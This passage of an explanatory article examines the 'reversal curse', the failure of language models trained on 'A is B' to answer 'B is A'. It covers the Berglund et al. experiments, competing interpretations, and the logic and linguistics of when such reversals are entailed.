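# Is failing to infer "B is A" from "A is B" a reasoning failure or expected behavior?

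## What was found, and what is in dispute?

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to produce a fact in one order after being trained on it in the other. After training on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", a model may well be able to say who Uriah Hawthorne is but not answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?". Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Few people dispute that it happens, but there is disagreement about what has failed and whether anyone should have expected better.

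### Weights and context

The models concerned are autoregressive: they learn to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. GPT-4 works this way, as do most chatbots. The probability that such a model gives to a whole text is the product of its predictions at each step,

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}),

where the x's are the tokens in order and the bar means "given". Each prediction depends only on what stands to its left.

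During training, a model predicts the next token at every position in a passage, and a program then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the actual next token a little more probable. After enough of these adjustments, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The fact is in the weights only in the sense that together they make the right continuation likely, and no one enters it as a record in a table.

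Pretraining is a model's first long training run, over very broad text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, using the same kind of adjustment. Researchers can use it to add facts that cannot have been in any model's earlier training data. They make up a person, write some sentences about that person and fine-tune a model on those sentences.

A user can also give a model a fact without any training, by typing it into the prompt. The fact is then "in context", meaning that it is part of the text the model is reading. The model's weights don't change, and the fact is gone in a new conversation. This is roughly like answering a question from a page on the desk, while using a fact stored in the weights is more like answering from memory. The comparison is loose because a model need not remember having read anything; training has only shifted its predictions.

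Owain Evans, who managed the project behind *The Reversal Curse*, makes a related distinction between out-of-context and in-context reasoning in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). Reasoning is out-of-context when a model reaches a conclusion that requires intermediate steps and those steps do not appear in the text. For example, a model that immediately answers that Camilo José Cela won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year of Taylor Swift's birth has presumably combined two facts from its weights. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989, the reasoning is in context. The reversal curse concerns what models can do out of context with a fact they saw only in training.

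### The result and its best-known example

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements about invented people, such as the composer Uriah Hawthorne, and then asked them forward and reverse questions. A forward question gives the item that came first in training and asks for the second, while a reverse question gives the second and asks for the first. The models could often answer forward questions but almost never reverse ones, whether the name or the description came first in training. Models that had seen the description first could not give the description when asked about the name, so the failure was not just due to unusual names being hard to produce.

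The researchers also tested whether a model had partly learned the reverse, which would make the right name more probable even if it wasn't the most probable. They found no sign of this in its output. Given "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", a model trained on the Hawthorne sentence gave "Uriah Hawthorne" no more probability than it gave a random name from the same invented set.

The experiments with invented people are better evidence than the best-known example, which involves real people. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name Tom Cruise when Berglund and colleagues asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They suspected that the training text seldom puts the parent before the celebrity. They could not check this because they did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and they called the experiment "not a direct test". In the online discussion after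 they announced the paper, a commenter also objected that people refer to Cruise's mother by different names, and one of the researchers agreed that the example was "not well chosen".

Evans credits two other groups with co-discovering the asymmetry in 2023. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data, while Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much individual training documents influence a model's output. The asymmetry has persisted as models have grown. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found that reverse questions were still harder for them than forward ones.

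### How the authors' own description changed

In the September 2023 abstract, which is the same in versions 1 and 2 of the paper, the authors wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". In the same sentence, they made a different criticism, that models "do not generalize a prevalent pattern in their training set".

The logical and statistical charges have different grounds. The logical charge rests on entailment. If Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, then the ninth Chancellor of Germany was Olaf Scholz, and anyone who accepts the first statement is committed to the second. The statistical charge rests on how people write. Writers vary their word order, so a body of text that contains a statement in one order is more likely than chance to contain it in the other. A learner could pick up that regularity with no grasp of logic, and the regularity might be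 absent from some unusual collection of texts even though the logical inference would still hold.

The abstract used the phrase "a failure of logical deduction" again when discussing the celebrities. The abstract of *The Reversal Curse* for a workshop at the 2023 NeurIPS conference kept the longer phrase, but it was gone by version 4, of May 2024. That version's abstract still said that models had not learned the pattern, and it now added that they can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in context. This addition is hard to reconcile with the old phrase, because a model that correctly reverses a sentence in its prompt can make the inference.

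The introduction changed much less. In 2023 the authors had already called the logical reading "one perspective" and "a simplification of the full picture", and both hedges remain in version 4. They hedged because language models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always true. A model might therefore have made the deduction in some sense but not state it when prompted, so no test of its answers could show directly that the deduction was missing. They were more confident in calling this a failure of meta-learning. They meant that a model that had learned well from its data how facts tend to recur would raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B", and these models did not.

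So the revision seems to bring the abstract into line with the introduction rather than reflect a change of mind. It still matters because many people read only the abstract. The logical description also remains in use. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues present the reversal curse as a case where models fail "in very simple logical reasoning".

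Evans recently described the reversal curse as "a fundamental limitation in out-of-context reasoning". This uses the word "reasoning" again, but in a wider sense that includes probabilistic and inductive inference. One of the authors had explained in the 2023 discussion that they meant their references to logic to include both. Some of the dispute over whether the reversal curse is a reasoning failure comes from this broader usage. A critic who objects that no rule of logic has been broken may be answering a narrower claim than the authors intended.

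### What kind of failure?

When a model cannot say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, at least four different things might have gone wrong.

The model might have failed to draw an inference, meaning that it has the premise but does not reach the conclusion that follows from it. This differs from making an invalid inference, which would require the model to derive something that does not follow. Naming the wrong composer does not prove that it derived anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, takes the strongest form of the reasoning view and calls the result a "clear, sharp failure in reasoning".

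The model might instead have missed a statistical pattern. Its training data states many facts in both orders, but it has not learned to expect the second order after seeing the first. This criticism doesn't depend on the inference being logically valid. Berglund and Evans lean toward this view in the revised paper, and *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* similarly describes the reversal curse as "a basic generalization failure".

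A third possibility is that the model never stored the fact in the direction the question needs. The weights would then link Hawthorne to the composition but not the composition to Hawthorne. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, took this view in the discussion of the paper, comparing the mechanism to a lookup table in which the reverse would need its own entry. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) offer some support in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They examined models whose training had included both directions, and what they found inside fitted two separate entries better than one shared fact.

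Finally, the model might have the fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it when asked the reverse question. The machine-learning researcher James Betker (2023), in *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, leans towards this reading and attributes the failure to "knowledge look-up" rather than to weak reasoning. Calderon and colleagues have since called a fact the model never stored an "empty shelf" and a stored fact it cannot reach a "lost key". They think most failures on reverse questions are lost keys.

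People do not always distinguish between these last two possibilities. Betker explains the Tom Cruise case by saying that the mother's name is rare in the training text, so the model has no reason to use capacity on learning what goes with it. That sounds more like a fact that was never stored than one that was stored but can't be retrieved. Coda-Forno and colleagues define the reversal curse as a failure to "retrieve" a fact, although their evidence is about separate storage.

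Some of the four claims are also compatible. A model might have no reverse entry because it never learned the pattern that would have led it to form one. Whether the model missed an inference depends on when it should have made it. When the model is asked "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", the prompt contains nothing about Hawthorne. Reversing the sentence about him would be trivial, but the model would first have to recall that sentence from the title at its end. Anyone who calls this a reasoning failure must therefore hold either that the model should have drawn the conclusion during training, or that it should search its memory better when it answers. Berglund and colleagues meant the first, since they located the failure of deduction in the "training process".

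### What does it mean to expect it?

"Expected" has two senses here, and people often slide from one to the other.

In one sense, behavior is expected if someone who knows the training method could have predicted it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse (2026)* explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, but not predicting A from a context that contains B, which is what the reverse question requires. Nanda found the result "pretty unsurprising" for similar reasons.

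In the other sense, "expected" means acceptable rather than predictable. Behavior is expected if a good learner with the same data and task would do the same. One commenter in the 2023 discussion argued by this standard that one-way lookup might be "a feature and not a bug", because many sentences with "is" are not true in reverse, two-way links are harder to build into a network than one-way links, and hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

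Marcus finds the result both unsurprising in its historical context and damning, which shows how far apart the two senses can be. He says he foresaw failures of this kind in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which gave reasons to expect them in the neural networks of the time, and he thinks nobody has properly dealt with those reasons since. Berglund and colleagues came close to the opposite combination. Their abstract called the failure "surprising", but one of them then remarked in the discussion that it was probably not a big deal in practice, since many facts appear in training in both directions. That remark is about the failure's practical effects and leaves open what a good learner would have done.

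Failing to infer "B is A" from "A is B" can therefore be both a reasoning failure and expected behavior, since a reasoning failure can be entirely predictable. The training objective explains why the model cannot reverse the sentence, but it does not settle whether to excuse the failure.

What counts as good learning also depends on what the model is for. A model meant to predict text loses little if it cannot answer a reversed question that almost nobody writes down. A user who wants answers has a stronger complaint, but only when "B is A" follows from the "A is B" in the training text, and with the English word "is" it often does not.

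## When does "A is B" entail "B is A"?

One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. Berglund and colleagues held that "A is B" entails "B is A" because "A is B" is equivalent to "A = B" and identity is symmetric. They are right that identity is symmetric. If a = b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. Since a is identical to a, b must also be identical to a. But in English "A is B" often does not mean "A = B", so the argument works only for some sentences.

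### Four uses of "is"

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in *On Concept and Object* (1892) that an equation is reversible, while the relation between a thing and a concept it falls under is not. He compared "The morning star is Venus" with "The morning star is a planet". In the first sentence, "is" works like an equals sign and could be replaced by "is no other than". In the second, it only joins the subject to the predicate. German can sometimes drop this second kind of "is" and use a verb ending to do the joining, so "dies Blatt ist grün" (this leaf is green) can become "dies Blatt grünt".

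Frege also criticized the logician Ernst Schröder for confusing that relation with the subordination of one concept to another, as in "every white horse is a horse". If having a property and belonging to a class also count as different uses, "is" has four uses. In the table, ∈ means "is a member of", ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Use of "is" | Example | Logical form | After swapping |
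|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cicero is Tully | c = t | "Tully is Cicero" follows |
| Predication | The apple is red | Ra | "Red is the apple" is at best the same claim in an odd order |
| Class membership | Socrates is a man | s ∈ M | "A man is Socrates" follows only if it means "some man is Socrates" |
| Class inclusion | A white horse is a horse | ∀x(Wx → Hx) | "A horse is a white horse" does not follow |

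In the last row, "B is A" could be true without following from "A is B". If all horses were white, "a horse is a white horse" would be true, but it still wouldn't follow from "a white horse is a horse", which is compatible with there being brown horses.

Class membership is less clear-cut than Frege's remark suggests. In *Descriptions* (1919), Bertrand Russell thought that "Socrates is human" ascribes a property but that "Socrates is a man" expresses an identity between Socrates and some man. He called it "a disgrace to the human race" that people use "is" for both. On his reading, "Socrates is a man" means that something is human and identical with Socrates, which can be reversed to "some man is Socrates". The reversed sentence is of little use, however, because billions of other people are also correct answers to "Who is a man?"

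### Aristotle's rules

Logicians call the swapping of subject and predicate conversion. Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, worked out when it is valid for statements about classes.

"No B is A" entails "no A is B". For example, if no pleasure is good, then no good thing is a pleasure. The rule holds because if some A were a B, it would be a B that is also an A, which contradicts "no B is A". "Some B is A" also entails "some A is B", because if no A were B, then by the first rule no B would be A.

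"Every A is B" entails "some B is A" if at least one A exists, but it does not entail "every B is A". Every man is an animal, but not every animal is a man. The existence condition is needed because modern logicians usually read "every man is an animal" as "if anything is a man, it is an animal". That would be true in a world with no men, where "some animals are men" would be false. People often infer "every B is A" from "every A is B" anyway, which matters when comparing them with models.

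"Some B is not A" does not entail "Some A is not B" either. Some animals are not men, but it does not follow that some men are not animals.

A model that reversed every "is" sentence would therefore infer many falsehoods. But Aristotle's rules relate one class to another, whereas "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" links a name to a phrase that is supposed to describe exactly one person.

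### What "the" adds

Such a phrase is a definite description. Frege's rule of thumb was that "the" with a singular noun marks an object, while "a" marks a concept. He knew of exceptions, such as "the horse is a four-legged animal", which is about horses in general, but he thought them easy to recognize. By this rule, "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" works like a name, so the sentence about Hawthorne is an equation and its reversal follows immediately.

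Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, denied that a description works like a name, so on his account the reversal needs a proof. He argued that "the", strictly used, involves uniqueness. "x was the father of Charles II" means that x begat Charles II and that anyone who begat Charles II is identical with x. The same analysis applies to Hawthorne. Let Cx mean "x composed *Abyssal Melodies*", let h be Hawthorne, and read ∃x as "there is an x such that" and ∧ as "and". Then "Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" becomes

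∃x [Cx ∧ ∀y(Cy → y = x) ∧ h = x].

Someone composed the piece, nobody else did, and Hawthorne is that someone.

For a sentence that begins with the description, Russell's example was "the author of *Waverley* was Scotch". He broke it into three claims: at least one person wrote *Waverley*, at most one person did, and whoever wrote it was Scotch. With "is Hawthorne" in place of "was Scotch", "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Hawthorne" becomes

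∃x [Cx ∧ ∀y(Cy → y = x) ∧ x = h].

The formulas differ only at the end, where one has h = x and the other x = h. Since identity is symmetric, neither formula can be true without the other. Both also simplify to

Ch ∧ ∀y(Cy → y = h),

that is, Hawthorne composed the piece and nobody else did. This version contains no "Hawthorne is …" or "… is Hawthorne" to turn around, so the two English sentences are just two ways of expressing it.

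Russell's analysis suggests that the equation "A = B" is a little too simple. He pointed out that "Scott is the author of *Waverley*" is a fact of literary history, while "Scott is Scott" is a truism, so the description cannot be just another name for Scott. On his view, even "the present King of France is the present King of France" is false, because there is no such king. Berglund and colleagues still get the right result for sentences like the one about Hawthorne, because the last clause of Russell's analysis is an identity, which has the symmetry they appeal to.

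If "the" is changed to "a", the reversal can fail. "Hawthorne is a composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" means only Ch. If Hawthorne wrote the piece with a friend, that sentence is true and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Hawthorne" is false. Yet "Hawthorne" would still be a correct, though incomplete, answer to "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" Answering the reverse question therefore requires less than fully reversing the sentence. A model that didn't take "the" to imply a sole composer would still have enough information to answer "Hawthorne".

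### Missing composers, tense and counting

The philosopher P. F. Strawson attacked Russell's theory in 1950. In *Strawson*, Cohen (2008) explains the disagreement using the sentence "The king of France is bald". Russell counted it as false because it entails that France has a king. Strawson held that it only presupposes a king, so it is neither true nor false if there isn't one. Cohen thinks the main weakness of Strawson's theory is that it allows sentences to be neither true nor false.

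Truth-value gaps could matter here because Strawson treated descriptions differently depending on how speakers use them. If a speaker uses a description to say something about a person, part of what the speaker states is that the description fits that person. If the speaker uses it to refer to someone, the speaker only presupposes that it fits. Suppose two people wrote *Abyssal Melodies* together. "Hawthorne is the composer" would then be false, while "The composer is Hawthorne" might be neither true nor false. But the two sentences can differ in this way only when neither is true. If "Hawthorne is the composer" is true, exactly one person composed the piece, so the presupposition holds and "The composer is Hawthorne" is also true, which means the entailment holds on both theories.

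It also doesn't matter that Hawthorne is invented. Entailment concerns what would have to be true if the training sentence were true.

Tense causes trouble only if it changes between the two statements. A commenter on a Language Log post, also titled *The Reversal Curse*, gave "Biden is President" as an example of a statement that is true for a limited time. "The President is Biden" is true for exactly the same time, so the reversal is safe if the date stays fixed. Another commenter, J. W. Brewer, noticed that "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" suggests that Scholz had left office, though he was still Chancellor in September 2023. Brewer thought that people asked "Who was the 46th President?" at that time might miss Joe Biden because they would be thinking of former presidents. The wording could plausibly mislead someone, but Biden would still be the correct answer.

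Brewer raises a more basic doubt about "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", which describes Scholz only if the count starts with the Federal Republic in 1949. If it starts with unification in 1871, the ninth was Friedrich Ebert, who served for a few months in 1918 and 1919. On one numbering, the same man was both the 12th and the 20th Chancellor during the Weimar period.

The Weimar case is harmless, since one person can be the only match for each of two descriptions. Scholz and Ebert are a problem because they both fit the same description under different conventions. Reversal is still valid, because once the convention is settled, both orders are true or both are false. But the reverse question is harder than the forward one, because someone asked for the ninth Chancellor has to guess which count is relevant, which Scholz's name would make clear. The later version of *The Reversal Curse*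 uses a better example, Valentina Tereshkova and "the first woman to travel to space", which does not depend on where one starts counting.

### Same truth, different use

Linguists also distinguish the two orders by what each sentence does. *Predication and identity in copular sentences* (Woodard, 2018) starts from the linguist Higgins's 1979 classification of sentences built around "be" into four types. A predicational sentence, such as "Hawthorne is a recluse", says something about a person already under discussion. A specificational sentence, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Hawthorne", supplies the person who fits a description. The other two types are identificational ("That man is Hawthorne") and equative ("Cicero is Tully").

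"Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" can be predicational or specificational. It is predicational when it answers "Who is Hawthorne?" and specificational when it answers "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", with the stress on "Hawthorne". Higgins found eight readings of a single sentence about the winner and the loser of an election.

Mikkelsen (2005), in *Copular Clauses*, argues that the two types share the same core, which joins an expression that refers to something with one that describes it, and that they differ in how the syntax arranges this core. If so, the description does not refer in either order, and even the difference that Strawson's theory seemed to create may disappear. *Specificational Copular Clauses as Inverted Predications with a Semantics of Equation* also treats the specificational sentence as a predication turned around, but gives it the meaning of an equation.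 The equation comes from a shift in the meaning of one part of the sentence, whereas in "Cicero is Tully" it comes from the verb. The two accounts disagree about how the sentence gets its meaning, but neither gives a reason to doubt the entailment in the Hawthorne case.

The two orders are less clearly equivalent with possessives. "Ana is my friend" leaves room for other friends, while "My friend is Ana" suggests that there is only one. Woodard discusses this contrast and arguments by Arregi and colleagues that the two orders differ in formal meaning as well as in use. Woodard thinks the logical notions of identity and predication cannot explain the different types of sentence, and that a good description has to draw mainly on how people use the parts of a sentence and which information they present as new.

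In the 2023 discussion, a commenter argued that a model that represented "A is B" and "B is A" identically would lose information, because the two can suggest different things to a listener. That is true, and a model needs that information to choose the order that suits the conversation. But Frege had already answered the stronger claim that a difference in wording blocks the inference. He distinguished the thought a sentence expresses from its shading or coloring, and held that only the thought matters to logic. If every change of wording counted as a change of content, he wrote, "logic would simply be crippled". A model can represent the difference in emphasis and still treat each sentence as true whenever the other is.

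### Swapping sides and taking the converse

The Tom Cruise example involves a different operation, taking the converse of a relation. "Mary is Tom's mother" expresses a relation between two people. Every relation has a converse, which holds from b to a whenever the original holds from a to b. For example, the converse of "parent of" is "child of", and the converse of "greater than" is "less than".

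"Mary is Tom's mother" can be reversed in several ways. Swapping the two sides of "is" gives "Tom's mother is Mary", which follows if Tom has only one mother. Taking the converse gives "Tom is a child of Mary", which follows without that assumption because a mother is a parent. Exchanging the names while keeping the relation gives "Tom is Mary's mother", which cannot also be true. Exchanging the names is valid only when the relation is symmetric, as "sibling of" is.

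"Mary is Tom's mother" entails "Tom is Mary's son" only if Tom is male, and "Tom is Mary's only son" only if Mary also has no other sons. Philip Anderson pointed out on Language Log that a mother may have several sons or only daughters. Another commenter, Chester Draws, thought that a logical thinker faced with several sons would name them all or ask which one the questioner meant, which seems right. Russell noticed that people say "the son of So-and-so" even when So-and-so has several, although he thought "a son" more correct. "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is loose in the same way. If she is Tom Cruise's mother and Cruise is male, then he is a correct answer, but not necessarily the only one.

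In *The Reversal Curse*, the facts about real celebrities have the forms "A's parent is B" and "B's child is A". The second form changes "parent" to "child" as well as swapping the names, and it doesn't follow from the first if "B's child" means B's only child. "A's parent is B" also can't be a strict identity when A has two parents. But it does entail "A is a child of B", which is enough to make A an acceptable answer.

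Berglund and colleagues suggested that future work look at other relations that models might fail to reverse. One example pairs "The cup is on the table" with "The table is under the cup", which is a converse and reasonable enough. Another pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", but this inference is invalid, so a model that refused to make it would be reasoning correctly. Rain implies a wet street, but the absence of rain does not imply a dry street, because someone may have washed the pavement. "Not X implies not Y" is equivalent to "Y implies X", so inferring it from "X implies Y" is the same mistake as converting "all A are B" to "all B are A".

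### Is it just caution?

Some readers thought the ambiguity of "is" excused the models. On Language Log, the commenter John from Cincinnati wrote that the result "can be defended as proper caution", citing Bill Clinton's remark that it depends on what the meaning of "is" is. The commenter pointed out that Socrates is a man, yet nobody concludes that "man" means the same as "Socrates". Anderson agreed and asked how a language model could learn which uses of "is" can be reversed.

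The commenter who had called one-way lookup a possible feature looked at their last ten tweets containing a phrase of the form "A is B" and found ten different meanings of "is", most of which did not reverse. Examples included "a white horse is a horse" and "that is OK by me". The commenter also argued that for every relation that can be reversed there is one like "mothered" that cannot, so a model would have to learn to reverse only particular classes of relation, which is harder than learning one general rule.

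This is a good argument against reversing every "A is B" sentence, but a much weaker defense of not reversing the sentence about Hawthorne, because an ambiguous word can occur in an unambiguous sentence. "Bank" has at least two meanings, but its meaning is clear in "She deposited a check at the bank."

Thomas Shaw made essentially this reply on Language Log. Shaw agreed that "is" is not always symmetric and that a model that always inferred "B is A" would be just as bad, but argued that something that reasons should be able to tell the cases apart, and that "the composer of" is unambiguous. Dennis Paul Himes said the clue is the article, with "the" implying identity and "a" implying membership, much as Frege had proposed in 1892. Even John from Cincinnati, whose comment defends caution, seems to have relied on the article when joking at the end that Language Log is the best blog on the internet,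 and the best blog on the internet is Language Log.

A commenter called AntC offered a subtler defense, that a model might not have learned that "ninth Chancellor of Germany" refers to only one person. Grammar alone may not settle that, especially when people use "the" loosely. But uncertainty about whether a piece had other composers is no reason to leave out the one name available. AntC also recalled a philosophical puzzle in which Tom believes that Tully denounced Catiline but not that Cicero did, because Tom does not know that Cicero is Tully. The models' case is different because their training text did state the identity, though in only one order.

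The defense from ambiguity therefore fails as a claim about what the sentence entails. This doesn't settle whether uncertainty about "is" could explain a complete lack of transfer, which is a question about learning.

### Which test sentences reverse

The main experiment in *The Reversal Curse* used invented names and descriptions, with each description "intended to denote a unique individual". One example is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Such sentences entail their reversals, by the same proof as for Hawthorne. The training text also included paraphrases, one of which describes Barrington as "known far and wide for being" the work's acclaimed director, so "is" was not the only wording that connected the name with the description.

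The simplest reverse prompt gives a description and asks who the person is. Others begin with a description and continue with a name and some new information, for example that the person "now enjoys a quiet life" or wrote a certain article. The training sentence doesn't imply the new information, but the researchers were testing only whether the model could supply the name, and the training sentence does determine which name fits the description.

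Their third experiment avoids the ambiguity in "A is B" because it used instructions, which do not have that form. Some models were trained on the wording "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Instructions are not true or false, so neither wording entails the other in the ordinary sense, but anyone who follows one has followed the other. The models trained with the question first could usually answer new test questions correctly, while those trained with the answer first almost never could. Ambiguity in "A is B" therefore cannot explain the difference.

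## What do the tests with invented people measure?

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate pairs of names and descriptions for invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne and Daphne Barrington. For their main experiment, they randomly sorted the pairs into three groups of thirty. Every training sentence put the name first in one group and the description first in another. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, but never both in the same document.

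Each document was one short sentence about one person. Every fact appeared in thirty wordings, because the researchers had found in earlier work that paraphrases help a model generalize. All thirty kept the same order, except that facts in the both-orders group had thirty wordings in each order, for a total of 900 + 900 + 1,800 = 3,600 documents. The researchers never tested the models on the both-orders facts. They included them as a hint to the models that facts in this collection tend to appear in both orders.

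The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on ten new prompts for each fact and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. They also ran a larger version of the experiment on one small model, with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each fact, for a total of 40,000 documents.

| Model and data | Order in training | Correct in the trained order | Correct in reverse |
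|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters; 3,600 documents | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters; 3,600 documents | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters; 40,000 documents | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters; 40,000 documents | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Forward scores for name-first facts are low partly because answers are marked word for word. The answer to "Who is Daphne Barrington?" is a long description, which is harder to match exactly than a name, especially when the training data contains a hundred wordings of it. Strict marking can't explain the reverse scores for the same facts, because the right answer there is just a name.

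Random guessing among thirty names would be right about 3.3% of the time, so 0.0% is worse than chance. A likely reason is that a model prompted with a description gives one of the names it has learned to produce after descriptions, and those names all belong to other people.

Changing the training settings made no difference for GPT-3 or Llama-7b, a model from Meta's first Llama family. Both models are now old, but Ma and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with a billion parameters on forward facts alone, and its reverse score was near zero.

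### Was the right name at least more probable?

A score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right name could have been a close second every time.

Berglund and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities as well. For each of the thirty name-first facts, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description and recorded the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right name and to a wrong name picked at random. They averaged each name's results over the ten prompts, then compared the two sets of thirty averages using one statistical test for a difference in the means and another for any difference between the distributions.

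This comparison covered four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each, or twelve runs in total. None showed a significant difference between the right name and a random one on either test. The smallest p-value was 0.07, in a run where the random name had the higher average log-probability. The right name's average log-probability was typically around −10.5, or roughly one chance in 36,000.

These tests could have missed a small effect. The published averages and p-values imply that most of the runs would have detected a difference only if the right name had been roughly three to five times as probable as the random one, so a model that had doubled Hawthorne's chances could have gone undetected. But the right name scored slightly below the random name in eleven of the twelve runs, whereas a small benefit would tend to put it above. Because the runs all used the same thirty facts, they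 are not independent, and they don't show that training made the right name less likely. They do make it unlikely that the models had partly learned the reversal.

This bears on the defense from ambiguity, which a commenter raised in the 2023 discussion. Berglund and colleagues replied that a model unsure whether a sentence can be reversed should still have raised the probability of the right name. Their reply seems correct, because a model that gave Hawthorne even a 10% chance of being the answer would have made his name thousands of times more probable than it was.

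Another commenter pointed out that the absence of "B is A" from the training data is itself evidence against "B is A", and asked why the evidence in favor should outweigh it. Perhaps it shouldn't always, but it would be a strange coincidence if the two balanced so exactly, at every model size, that Hawthorne was as likely as a name picked at random.

### Reversed instructions

The experiment on instructions, which avoids the word "is", showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Berglund and colleagues used 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". Models answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly when the training instructions put the question first, but less than 7% when they put the answer first. This held for Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Most of the correct answers in the second case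 were probably guesses, because a model can sometimes be right by giving any answer it has learned that suits the question.

For 1,000 of the 1,100 pairs, the training data also contained a worked example with the question followed by its answer. The models trained on answer-first instructions thus saw 1,000 pairs in both orders, and they still failed on the remaining 100. A lack of examples might explain the failure in the main experiment, where only thirty facts appeared in both orders, but it is a less plausible explanation here.

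### Real celebrities

In the experiment that produced the Tom Cruise example, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It could do so 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity 33% of the time, though a chart caption in the same paper gives 28%. They allowed ten attempts and required only one success, because a parent may have other children whom the model could correctly name instead.

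The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The 79% covers all the celebrities' parents, while the 33% covers only the parents GPT-4 had already named. Its forward score on those 1,573 pairs is therefore 100%. Choosing facts this way exaggerates the gap, just as students picked for their high marks on one test will tend to do worse on the next, even if both tests are equally hard.

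Names are another problem besides the unknown training data, since parents may go by several names and an obscure name may belong to several people. One commenter noted that "Tom Cruise" brings the famous one to mind, whereas no Mary Lee Pfeiffer is famous enough to be the obvious one. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, so some failures may be refusals. The prompt made it easy to decline by including "I don't know" among its sample replies.

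To deal with refusals, Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-1 base models, which were not trained as chat assistants. They measured the probability of the right name, so the models could not refuse. All the models were still much better at identifying the parent than the child. Using models that had played no part in choosing the pairs also helps with the selection problem, although other models are probably more likely to get a fact right if GPT-4 does.

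A novel is a cleaner real-world example because its sentences come in a known order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that GPT-4 could predict the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. This shows how much the direction of recall can matter for text a model knows well, but it doesn't test logic, because one sentence of a novel doesn't entail the one before it.

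### What invention buys, and what it costs

Because the people were invented, the researchers knew every sentence from which a model could have learned a fact about them, and the order in which each sentence stated it. If a model had answered the reverse question correctly, it could not have learned the answer from a leaked sentence in that order.

The drawback of these tests is that a model has no other information about the invented people. A real composer appears in reviews, concert programs and other musicians' biographies, and each mention offers another way to get from the music to the name. For Hawthorne, the training data contain only one fact, worded thirty ways. None of those wordings starts with the music, which is unnatural, because people who write about a composer thirty times will normally do so at least once.

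A commenter in the 2023 discussion suspected that pretraining makes the reversal harder to learn. A strong model has learned to treat an unfamiliar name as belonging to nobody in particular, so fine-tuning has to overcome this as well as teach the new fact. The commenter predicted that smaller models might do better. But the models in the main experiment ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and none could reverse the facts. The suggestion also doesn't explain why the same models could answer forward questions about the same unfamiliar people.

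A more basic difficulty is that training a model on a sentence is not the same as telling it that the sentence is true. Another commenter made a related objection to the phrase "the LLM read its corpus", because training only updates a model. A person who hears that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, believes it and then can't say who the composer is has had a failure of reasoning or memory. But if training has only made a model more likely to write "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" after "Uriah Hawthorne is", it isn't obvious that the model has a premise to reason from.

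The forward scores partly answer this. The test prompts used new wordings, so the models had learned more than to complete the exact training sentences. Later research on implanting facts also suggests that this kind of training can do more than teach a phrase. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on generated documents that presented false facts as true, then measured how far the models had come to believe them. The training worked best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the facts directly, as thirty paraphrases of one sentence do. How realistic the documents were mattered much less.

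In the same experiments, however, the person or institution making a claim had little effect on the models, whereas people normally consider who is telling them something. Training seems to depend more on how consistently and plainly the text repeats the claim, so "accepting a premise" may be a poor description of training even when it works.

Berglund and colleagues are right that a model might deduce the reverse without stating it, which rules out a direct test, but that isn't a good reason to think these models did so. They readily named the right composer when training had put the description first. Anyone who thinks they also deduced the name when training had put it first, but didn't state it, needs to explain why that happened only with this order, and why the deduction didn't raise the name's probability.

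### Do people use a general rule?

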